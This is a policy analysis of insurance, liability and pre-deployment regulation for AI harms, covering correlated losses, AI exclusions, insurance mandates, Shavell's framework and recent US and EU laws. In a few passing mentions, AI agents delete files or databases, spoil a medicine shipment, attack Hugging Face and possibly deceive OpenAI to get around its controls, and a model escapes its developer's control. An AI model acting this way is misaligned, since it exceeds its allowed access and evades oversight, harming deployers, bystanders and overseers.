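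This ignorance leads to adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy. Suppose half of all deployers have a 1% chance of a $10 million claim and the other half have a 3% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge at least $200,000. The careful deployers have expected claims of only $100,000 and may decide not to buy. The insurer would then be left with the careless ones, whose expected claims are $300,000 each.

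In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, over 90% of businesses believed they needed insurance against AI risks. Interest was higher among firms that used generative AI extensively or had had a serious incident.

Insurers normally set prices partly from past claims, but claims data on AI goes out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that rate, a two-year-old claim would involve a system that could handle tasks only 1/64 as long as today's. The paper suggests that insurers also use the results of tests on current systems, much as cyber insurers can pay experts to try to break into a customer's network.

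### Why correlation matters

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million, each with a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount. It expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 claims ($31 million), and the total will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500.

If every policyholder uses the same AI model and claims arise only from a flaw that affects them all, the insurer's expected cost is still $100 million a year, but it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

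Insurers can usually avoid having many customers claim at once by selling to customers in different places and industries. This works for hurricanes but less well for AI, because firms everywhere use the same few models. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Even an insurer whose customers were split equally among three models with unrelated flaws could face very large losses.

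| How claims arise | Expected cost a year | Risk of a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $100 million | Under 0.2% chance of more than $200 million |
| From three models with unrelated flaws | $100 million | About 3% chance of at least $3.3 billion |
| From one model | $100 million | 1% chance of $10 billion |

An insurer needs investors' money to pay for a bad year, and investors want a return for risking it. If they require an extra 5% a year, an insurer that keeps $200 million available for independent claims has to charge about $105,000 per policy. One that keeps $10 billion available has to charge about $570,000, even though its customers are no more likely to have an accident.

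The higher price is 5.7% of the amount insured. This is close to the range insurers gave Trout. They told him they might cover an AI catastrophe for about 6–10% of the policy limit a year if the limit was no more than a few hundred million dollars. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5%.

Real AI losses are probably partly correlated across firms. A flaw that makes AI agents delete files would do little damage to a firm that had given its agent read-only access, but nobody knows how many firms are that careful. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that he was much more worried about a failure in a widely used model that caused thousands of claims at once.

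Insurers can pass some of a large risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. This spreads the loss further, but losses are still correlated if many insurers' customers rely on the same model.

### Insurance that nobody meant to sell

Aon estimates that policies that don't mention AI account for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) gives examples of this "silent" cover: a policy for employment disputes may cover discrimination by a hiring tool, and a cyber or property policy may cover lost business when a logistics system fails. A firm with silent cover may be well insured, but it can't be sure until it makes a claim, and its insurer has probably charged nothing for the risk.

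Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for insurers across the United States. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the policy most firms rely on when an outsider sues them over an injury or damaged property. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what each one excludes.

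| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The choice of form could matter a great deal to the delivery firm in the earlier example, whose AI agent spoiled a shipment of medicine. If a patient who took a spoiled dose sued the firm, its insurer could refuse to pay under CG 40 47 but not under CG 40 48, which does not exclude claims for bodily injury.

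It is unclear how many insurers will use the forms. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI losses. It also counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. But approval doesn't require an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its own. W. R. Berkley proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which is much broader than ISO's wording.

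Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to AI exclusions in October 2026. The head of its broking business wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would advise clients to use other insurers if one insisted on the exclusion. Its chief executive said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad, and it has enough clients to influence insurers.

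The exclusions seem to have kept spreading since. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported on 13 November that they were appearing in professional liability policies as well as general liability ones, and that most clients hadn't checked their cover. A week earlier, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reported a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers. She said insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it. Verisk was also considering optional exclusions for AI agents.

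In 2026, the think tank RAND described a mismatch between firms' rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market, especially in the United States. It warned that AI losses don't fit neatly into existing types of insurance, which leaves room for disputes about who pays.

### What specialist insurers offer

Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) specialise in AI risks, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25–50 million per customer.

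These limits may be enough for a booking firm or a small software vendor, but they are far too low for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which would pay 1.5% of a $20 billion loss. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover for these liabilities if anyone sold it.

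Insurance also tends to exclude correlated losses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the company that supplies the underlying model, because they consider such losses uninsurable for now. This makes sense for an insurer that needs to stay solvent, but it leaves deployers covered for their own mistakes and not for faults in the model, which they can do very little about.

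Even when a policy covers AI, the payout can depend on how it defines a single event. For example, a flawed AI agent might give bad advice to 2,000 customers, who lose $10,000 each. The deployer's policy might have a $5 million limit and make the deployer pay the first $50,000 of every claim. If the policy treats the flaw as one event, the insurer pays $5 million. If it treats each customer's loss as a separate event, no claim reaches $50,000 and the insurer pays nothing. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recommend that policies specify when several losses count as a single event.

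The AIUC-led report also forecasts that policies worth billions of dollars could be available by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Employees of insurers, brokers and AI developers contributed to the report, so the forecast is more an ambition for the industry than an independent prediction.

### Can insurers make AI safer?

Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard. This happens if a firm had too little reason to take care before it bought insurance, and the insurer's demands increase care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

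He thinks the potential is greatest for catastrophic accidents that harm people who aren't customers. Those people can't punish a careless firm by switching to a competitor, and managers of young companies tend to neglect rare disasters. An insurer with a lot at stake has reason to worry about such disasters, and it can't wait for several to happen before adjusting its prices.

An insurer may also gain from precautions that no single customer would pay for. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of a house built to resist fire, which also protects the houses next door. The owner ignores that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street takes it into account. Similarly, an insurer that covers several AI developers would benefit if one developer's safety research helped the others.

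Studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites fit this theory. Insurance seems to have reduced rare, severe accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. For frequent, minor pollution, the studies found that insurance either helped weakly or increased harm. Trout also points to workers' compensation in the United States, where insurers sent inspectors into factories after the law made employers responsible for injuries. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, but factories changed in many other ways during that time, so it is hard to know how much of the decline insurers caused.

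In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and offer discounts to firms that adopted them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to improve security.

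*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) attributes this mainly to insurers' inability to judge individual firms. Insurers relied on questionnaires, and a firm could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) while leaving it off for some old accounts. Premiums depended mostly on revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security often saved nothing. The paper adds that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep assessments light, and an insurer that refused could lose business to a competitor.

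They expect AI to be harder still. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents, insurers have few experts who could inspect a model, and there is less agreement about which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to produce good data.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers have broadly agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that detects intrusions on individual computers. AI should also be easier to test than nuclear power was in its early years, because an insurer can fairly cheaply hire people to attack a live AI system. Schwarcz and Wolff maintain that many cyber insurers still use questionnaires to avoid annoying clients. Both accounts could be right about different insurers, since those that write the largest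 policies have the most reason to inspect.

More troubling, a liability insurer can save money without preventing any harm. After a cyberattack, the insurer's lawyers sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because a claimant could use those findings as evidence of negligence. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout accepts this criticism, and both he and his opponents favour laws that make companies disclose more about AI incidents and safeguards.

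### What crude prices can do

Trout also argues that insurance can help even if insurers can't tell careful firms from careless ones. A premium based on revenue or the number of tasks still rises when a firm deploys its AI system more widely.

For example, a developer's new product might cause $40 million a year in expected harm, which a $10 million safety check would halve. The developer has so few assets that it expects to pay only a fifth of any harm. Without insurance, the check would cut its expected payments by only $4 million a year, so it won't buy the check. If the product earns $25 million a year before accident costs, the developer will launch it without the check and expect to make $17 million.

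Now suppose the law requires full insurance, and the insurer charges $40 million whether or not the developer buys the check. The developer still has no reason to buy the check, but it would lose $15 million a year on the product, so it won't launch it. The requirement prevents a harmful deployment even though the insurer knows nothing about the developer's precautions.

The same policy would make a rich developer less careful. Without insurance, a developer that could pay for all the harm would save $20 million by buying the $10 million check. With a flat premium and full cover, the check would save it nothing. Crude pricing therefore helps most when firms are judgment-proof or deploy too much, but it can reduce safety when firms already had good reason to take care. Leaving part of each loss with the policyholder would limit this effect.

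An insurer can also set conditions without adjusting the price. For example, it could refuse to cover any AI agent with unrestricted access to a production database. The insurer would need to check only one setting, and the rule would have helped many of the firms that had accidents in 2026.

Insurance won't improve safety if the developer expects to owe little. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy draft, argues that insurance probably can't make companies bear their costs without liability. If a contract caps a developer's liability at a year's fees and people outside the contract can't win in court, the developer's insurer has very little reason to inspect anything.

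Trout prefers strict liability for catastrophes, because an insurer would then gain more from preventing harm than from arguing about fault. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could make insurance much more expensive and hurt the people it is meant to protect. That seems a serious objection to a rule that covers every AI injury, but it is weaker against one limited to a few catastrophic risks, where the alternative may be that nobody pays.

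### How to design an insurance mandate

Judgment-proof developers have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, so Trout proposes making it compulsory. He warns that a badly designed mandate would achieve very little.

His example of a bad mandate applies to many developers and deployers, covers a wide range of harms and requires about $100 million of cover. Insurers would compete for these customers, exclude catastrophes where the law allowed it and spend little time on each policy. The largest technology companies could satisfy the law with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive isn't independent of its parent, which still bears any loss the captive pays.

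Trout's preferred insurance mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers and to specific catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. The policy couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and cover from a captive, an insurer owned by the developer, wouldn't count.

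No insurer seems likely to offer such a policy now. Trout expects private supply to fail at limits much above $500 million, so he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies pool their money in a joint underwriting association. The threat of this more expensive alternative would give developers a reason to form the mutual.

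A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members and would return any surplus to them. Members would also have a financial reason to complain about a reckless competitor. Trout thinks mutuals have the best record of preventing losses and that specialist insurers do better than general ones.

Cost isn't the main obstacle. Even if the premium were 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026. The same premium would be twice Cohere's revenue in May 2025, so the mandate would have to exempt small developers or require less cover from them.

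Capital is a bigger problem. A mutual of five developers that each paid $200 million a year would need two years without a claim to save enough for one $2 billion payment. Until then, members or outside investors would have to provide the money. A new method of attack might also work on several developers' models, causing losses for several members at once, and pooling can't remove that risk. Some members may also be unwilling to let a rival's engineers inspect their systems.

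Catastrophe bonds could supply part of the capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a regular return. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the money would go towards the losses and the investors would lose some or all of it. Investors who own many other assets can tolerate this risk better than an insurer that has sold a thousand similar policies. It would be hard to define "catastrophe" in a way that covers the right events and leaves little room for dispute.

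Relying on insurers also raises the question of who should decide how safe is safe enough. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable and don't have to consider harms beyond their own losses. An insurer, like a developer with limited assets, gains nothing from reducing a disaster's damage if the total would still exceed the most it has to pay.

### How insurers have priced rare disasters

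Insurers' record on earlier catastrophes gives some idea of what to expect. Trout looks at their loss ratio, which is the claims they pay divided by the premiums they earn. A ratio of 40–60% is usually about right, and one above 90% suggests they charged too little or were unlucky.

Cyber insurers have done fairly well by this measure. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world. Estimates of insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, and early reports suggested that premiums didn't rise much afterwards.

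These figures show that insurers can protect themselves. They are much weaker evidence that victims were protected, because many policies had low limits or excluded catastrophes. Insurance covered roughly 30% of NotPetya's worldwide cost of about $10 billion. A low loss ratio could mean that insurers had priced the risk correctly or that they had declined to cover most of it.

Ransomware claims pushed up cyber insurers' loss ratios in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, which moved employees onto poorly protected home computers. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in claims to 2019 and 2020. If it began in 2019, the pandemic can't be the whole explanation, and insurers had misjudged a risk central to their business.

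The pandemic hurt some insurers much more than others. Life insurers knew that an epidemic could kill many policyholders at once, included this in their models and held capital for it, and they came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses against interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against some of them. The same could happen to insurers with silent AI cover.

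The market for terrorism insurance failed more severely. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion, and insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Banks often require insurance before they lend, so some large construction projects stopped until the federal government intervened.

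An AI catastrophe could lead to a similar withdrawal. Firms that had nothing to do with the accident might lose their cover at the next renewal, just when their customers and lenders were most anxious about AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown that insurers worsened by withdrawing cover. This is a worst-case scenario, but direct damage is clearly only part of the potential loss.

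### Risks that insurers know they might misjudge

Trout concludes that insurers fail when they haven't thought of a risk, but can handle one they have identified, even if they are very unsure how likely it is. Before 2000, for example, insurers had heard so much about the "millennium bug" that they excluded losses from it and pressed customers to fix their computers. He recommends exercises in which insurers work through possible AI disasters, so that fewer come as a surprise.

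The distinction is useful but easier to draw after the event. American insurers barely reacted to terrorism before 2001, even though attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. They knew about the risk but had not imagined an attack on the scale of September 11. Life insurers' knowledge of pandemics did not help insurers in other parts of the industry. An insurer that has considered an AI agent deleting one customer's database may not have considered a single update causing agents to delete thousands.

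Identifying a risk may also lead an insurer to exclude it, as Trout recognises. An exclusion keeps the insurer solvent and warns customers that they have no cover, but the loss stays with whoever would have borne it without insurance. For insurers to take on AI catastrophes, they need to be both aware of the danger and willing to cover it. The exclusions of 2026 suggest that their awareness is growing faster than their willingness.

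### Signs that a private market will not form

Insurance that is unavailable today may become available later. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and better data could solve some of the present difficulties. The following signs are more worrying than a current lack of cover, and a deployer can check for most of them with a broker's help.

- Nobody will quote for anything close to the worst plausible loss. If the most that all insurers together will offer is $50 million against a possible loss of $2 billion, they can carry 2.5% of it.
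- The policies on offer exclude the event that makes the deployment high-stakes. A hospital may have plenty of cover for leaked data and none for patients injured by a fault in the underlying model.
- One failure could hit a large proportion of an insurer's customers, and neither reinsurers nor bond investors will take the excess. More years of claims data won't solve this while firms depend on the same few models.
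- Insurers withdraw from the whole market after a single large loss, including from customers with good safety records. This suggests that they had never had a reliable estimate of the risk.
- The firms in control of the risk don't try to buy cover because they don't expect to pay for the harm. Clearer liability or a mandate could create demand, but neither guarantees that insurers will supply it.

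A very high premium is harder to interpret. If insurers charge $30 million a year to cover a deployment that earns $20 million, they may be overcharging because they know too little. But if independent experts also put the expected harm at about $30 million, the market is working, and the deployer should take the price as a reason not to go ahead.

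## Decide whether rules must be set before deployment

Liability and insurance encourage care by making someone pay after an accident. A government can also require precautions in advance, such as testing a model or limiting what an AI agent may do. Such rules make sense if firms would otherwise have too little reason to take those precautions and officials know enough to choose them well.

### Shavell's four considerations

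Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: what firms and regulators know about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which is an advantage if the firm knows more than the regulator. AI developers usually do, because they have the training records, test results and unreleased models. A regulator that knows less will set rules that are too strict for some firms and too lax for others. A government may still know more than any developer about biological weapons or foreign hackers. Developers also struggle to explain why their models fail, but this favours regulation only if officials would understand the failures better.

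Firms' limited assets favour rules, because liability gives a firm no reason to prevent harm that it could never pay for.

The chance that whoever causes a harm will escape a lawsuit is another reason to set rules before deployment. Shavell had in mind harms that are spread thinly over many victims, take years to appear or are hard to trace to their source. AI agents can cause all three kinds. If an anonymous operator had run the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the company might never have learned whom to sue.

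Limited assets and the chance of escaping liability compound each other. Suppose the victims of an accident have a 50% chance of identifying the developer and, if they do, a 60% chance of winning in court, and the developer can pay only 40% of the award. The developer then expects to pay 12% of the harm it causes, so its incentive to prevent that harm is about an eighth of what it should be.

Running costs usually favour liability, because courts act only after someone suffers a loss, while inspectors cost money every year. Inspecting 20,000 deployers at $50,000 each would cost $1 billion a year, while inspecting five frontier developers at $5 million each would cost only $25 million. American states have kept costs down by regulating very few firms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law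 does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them.

For a booking firm's scheduling tool, all four considerations favour liability or are roughly neutral. The losses are modest and the customers know whom to blame. The considerations conflict for a model that could help someone attack hospital networks. Its developer knows far more than any official about what the model can do, but might pay for only a small part of the damage, in which case it has too little reason to act on what it knows.

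### Why using both can beat either

Shavell concluded that many risks call for both liability and regulation. Suppose a small developer could cause a $2 billion accident and a large one a $10 billion accident. Both developers have a 2% chance of an accident each year. Basic precautions cost $10 million a year and reduce the chance to 1%. Full precautions cost $40 million a year and reduce it to 0.5%.

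If everyone's losses are counted, the small developer should take basic precautions and the large one should take full precautions. But after an accident, the small developer could pay at most $800 million and the large one at most $8 billion. A regulator that can't tell which developer is more dangerous has to set the same rule for both.

| Approach | Small developer's precautions | Large developer's precautions | Precautions plus expected losses, per year |
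|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | None | Full | $130 million |
| Basic rule alone | Basic | Basic | $140 million |
| Full rule alone | Full | Full | $140 million |
| Basic rule and liability | Basic | Full | $120 million |

The combination works because the rule makes the small developer take some care, while liability gives the large one a reason to do more than the rule requires. The combination saves $10 million a year compared with liability alone, so adding the rule is worthwhile only if it costs less than that to run.

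If following the rules protected firms from lawsuits, the large developer in the example would stop at basic precautions, and the total cost would go back up to $140 million. This is why Shavell argued that compliance should not automatically excuse a firm from liability.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) give another reason to use both, in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. Under negligence, a firm may not know in advance what a court will consider reasonable care. Depending on the degree of uncertainty, it may take too much care to avoid liability, or too little because extra care might not protect it. A rule can correct the shortfall. If liability also applies, the best rule requires less care than would be ideal, since the threat of a lawsuit leads firms to make up some of the difference.

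This fits AI quite well, because a deployer today can't be sure whether a court would expect a person to approve every deletion by an AI agent. A rule requiring at least a recent backup would settle one point and leave the court to decide whether the deployer should have done more.

### What the enacted laws provide

The EU's AI Act has the broadest duties. Those for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" took effect in August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

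California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must explain how the developer deals with catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

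New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definitions, but Illinois adds an annual independent audit from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act, including the duty to follow its own framework. The audit doesn't establish that the framework is any good, and a developer that promises less is easier to audit and less likely to break its promises.

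Two California laws from September 2026 deal with AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). From January 2029, the companion law bars anyone from selling certain AI audits without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

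| Law | Compensation | Care | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None | Testing, risk reduction and security; fines of up to 3% of turnover | Incident reports to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | None | Duty to follow the developer's own framework; up to $1 million per violation | Public framework; incident reports within 15 days |
| California SB 813 | None | Voluntary audits | Auditors' annual reports on their methods |
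| California AB 1405 | None | Independence rules for auditors | Public register of auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Own framework and compulsory audit; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Redacted audit reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Own framework; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Public framework; incident reports within 72 hours |

None of these laws makes an AI developer buy insurance or gives accident victims a new right to compensation. The EU Act does require insurance from notified bodies, the private organisations that inspect some high-risk systems. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue under SB 53, but people harmed by a model cannot. Illinois expressly rules out private lawsuits for violations of its Act, and New York's law did the same in its December 2025 form, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE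 Act*. None of the ten section headings in the amended New York bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), refers to insurance or compensation. In Europe, victims must rely on other law, such as the Product Liability Directive.

The American laws also don't protect a certified firm from lawsuits. SB 53 and SB 315 leave existing remedies alone. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide it. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version, from 2025, that could have protected developers from civil claims over their certified models. The enacted version fits Shavell's argument better, since a developer with a good audit can still be held liable.

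The penalties are tiny for the largest developers. At Anthropic's July 2026 rate of revenue, $1 million is about eight minutes' income. By contrast, the maximum EU fine for a company with $65 billion in turnover would be $1.95 billion. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state's legislature originally set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million, then reduced them to $1 million and $3 million. A developer might commit several violations at once, and a public finding against it could cost more than the penalty. Still, a rich developer seems unlikely to delay a profitable model because of these sums alone. Only the state attorney general can collect the penalties, and in Illinois the money goes into a fund run by the attorney general's office.

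The laws help most by generating information, although insurers and victims will see little of it. The three states exempt incident reports from public disclosure and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. New York's reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The department could learn a lot about which AI risks insurers are mispricing, but the law gives insurers no right to the individual reports.

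Many informative accidents may never be reported to the regulator. Under the state definitions, a "critical safety incident" usually involves death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. It might count if the AI agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but not if OpenAI had designed the test to bring out that behaviour. Aviation regulators learn from near misses because they are much more common than crashes, and a law that mainly requires reports of disasters misses most of that kind of evidence about AI.

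### What Congress and the industry have proposed

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on private inspectors. Developers would publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Commerce Department would license the inspectors and could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

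Anthropic's own draft bill would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a system of registered evaluators who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the judge might have to decide within days on evidence that few people outside the company understand.

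Other proposals rely on lawsuits. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an AI agent that they knew, or should have known, could hack. MeriTalk reports that operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking losses. The bill would help a victim like Hugging Face more than any of the enacted laws. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which already counts the cost of investigating an attack and restoring data as a loss, so a victim would not have to overcome the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

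Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would go further by making developers strictly liable for some harms and barring them from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Under such a law, a liability cap of one year's fees might be unenforceable. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that on 7 October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks.

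In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill with the opposite aim, to limit developers' liability for "critical harms". One argument for such a limit is that owing $200 billion gives a developer no extra incentive to take care if it can't pay that much. But a limit below the developer's assets would deprive victims of money it could have paid and weaken its incentive to take care.

Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

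| Proposal | Compensation | Care | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No new right reported | Licensed inspectors; power to suspend development | Public plans; incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft | No new right reported | Registered evaluators; court-ordered halts | Public reports; incident reports |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Civil liability for hacking | Criminal and civil liability | Evidence from lawsuits |
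| Blackburn draft | Negligence and strict liability claims | Limits on liability caps; compulsory federal evaluations | Audit reports |
| House Democratic draft | Easier claims for damages | Greater risk of a lawsuit | Evidence from lawsuits |
| Senate Democratic framework | No new right reported | Measures against catastrophic risks | Not reported |
| Illinois liability limit | Less than under existing law | Smaller threat of damages | No clear gain |
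| White House accord | None | Voluntary internal controls | Outside auditor |

None of the federal proposals appears to include compulsory insurance. Some bills would help victims sue, but they do little about developers that can't pay damages. Other bills would create inspectors, which does little for victims.

None of the bills had become law when the November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

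The new Democratic majorities make a federal law more likely but far from certain. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they would need 60 senators to end a filibuster. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take about 290 representatives and 67 senators. The states may therefore act first, especially as Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.

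### The case for licensed private inspectors

The FRONTIER Act resembles a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the specialist knowledge to write good AI rules, while companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public. They propose that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required results.

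Private inspection addresses the problem that developers know more than officials. A private inspector can pay engineers more than a government department usually can, and can change its tests as soon as a new model makes them obsolete. The government still has to judge whether the inspectors are getting results, but that may be easier than judging every model itself. It may not be easier for rare catastrophes, because two inspectors could both go ten years without a disaster even if one were much worse at preventing them.

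Dean Ball, a policy analyst, prefers a voluntary system. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes protecting developers certified by an approved private body from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give developers a reason to join without legally requiring them to. Ball also wants to spare developers inconsistent standards set by dozens of courts, whose judges may not understand the technology.

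Ball's bargain is narrower than complete immunity, but as in the worked example, a developer that meets the standard has less reason to exceed it. The bargain also shifts some losses to victims. If a customer with no assets misuses a certified model, the victim can't recover damages from the customer or the developer. The bargain would be easier to defend if the certificate required the developer to pay into a fund for those victims.

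### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

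In its 2020 final report, the House Transportation Committee described a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees in this role who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Because of this deception, airline pilots' manuals contained no information about the software.

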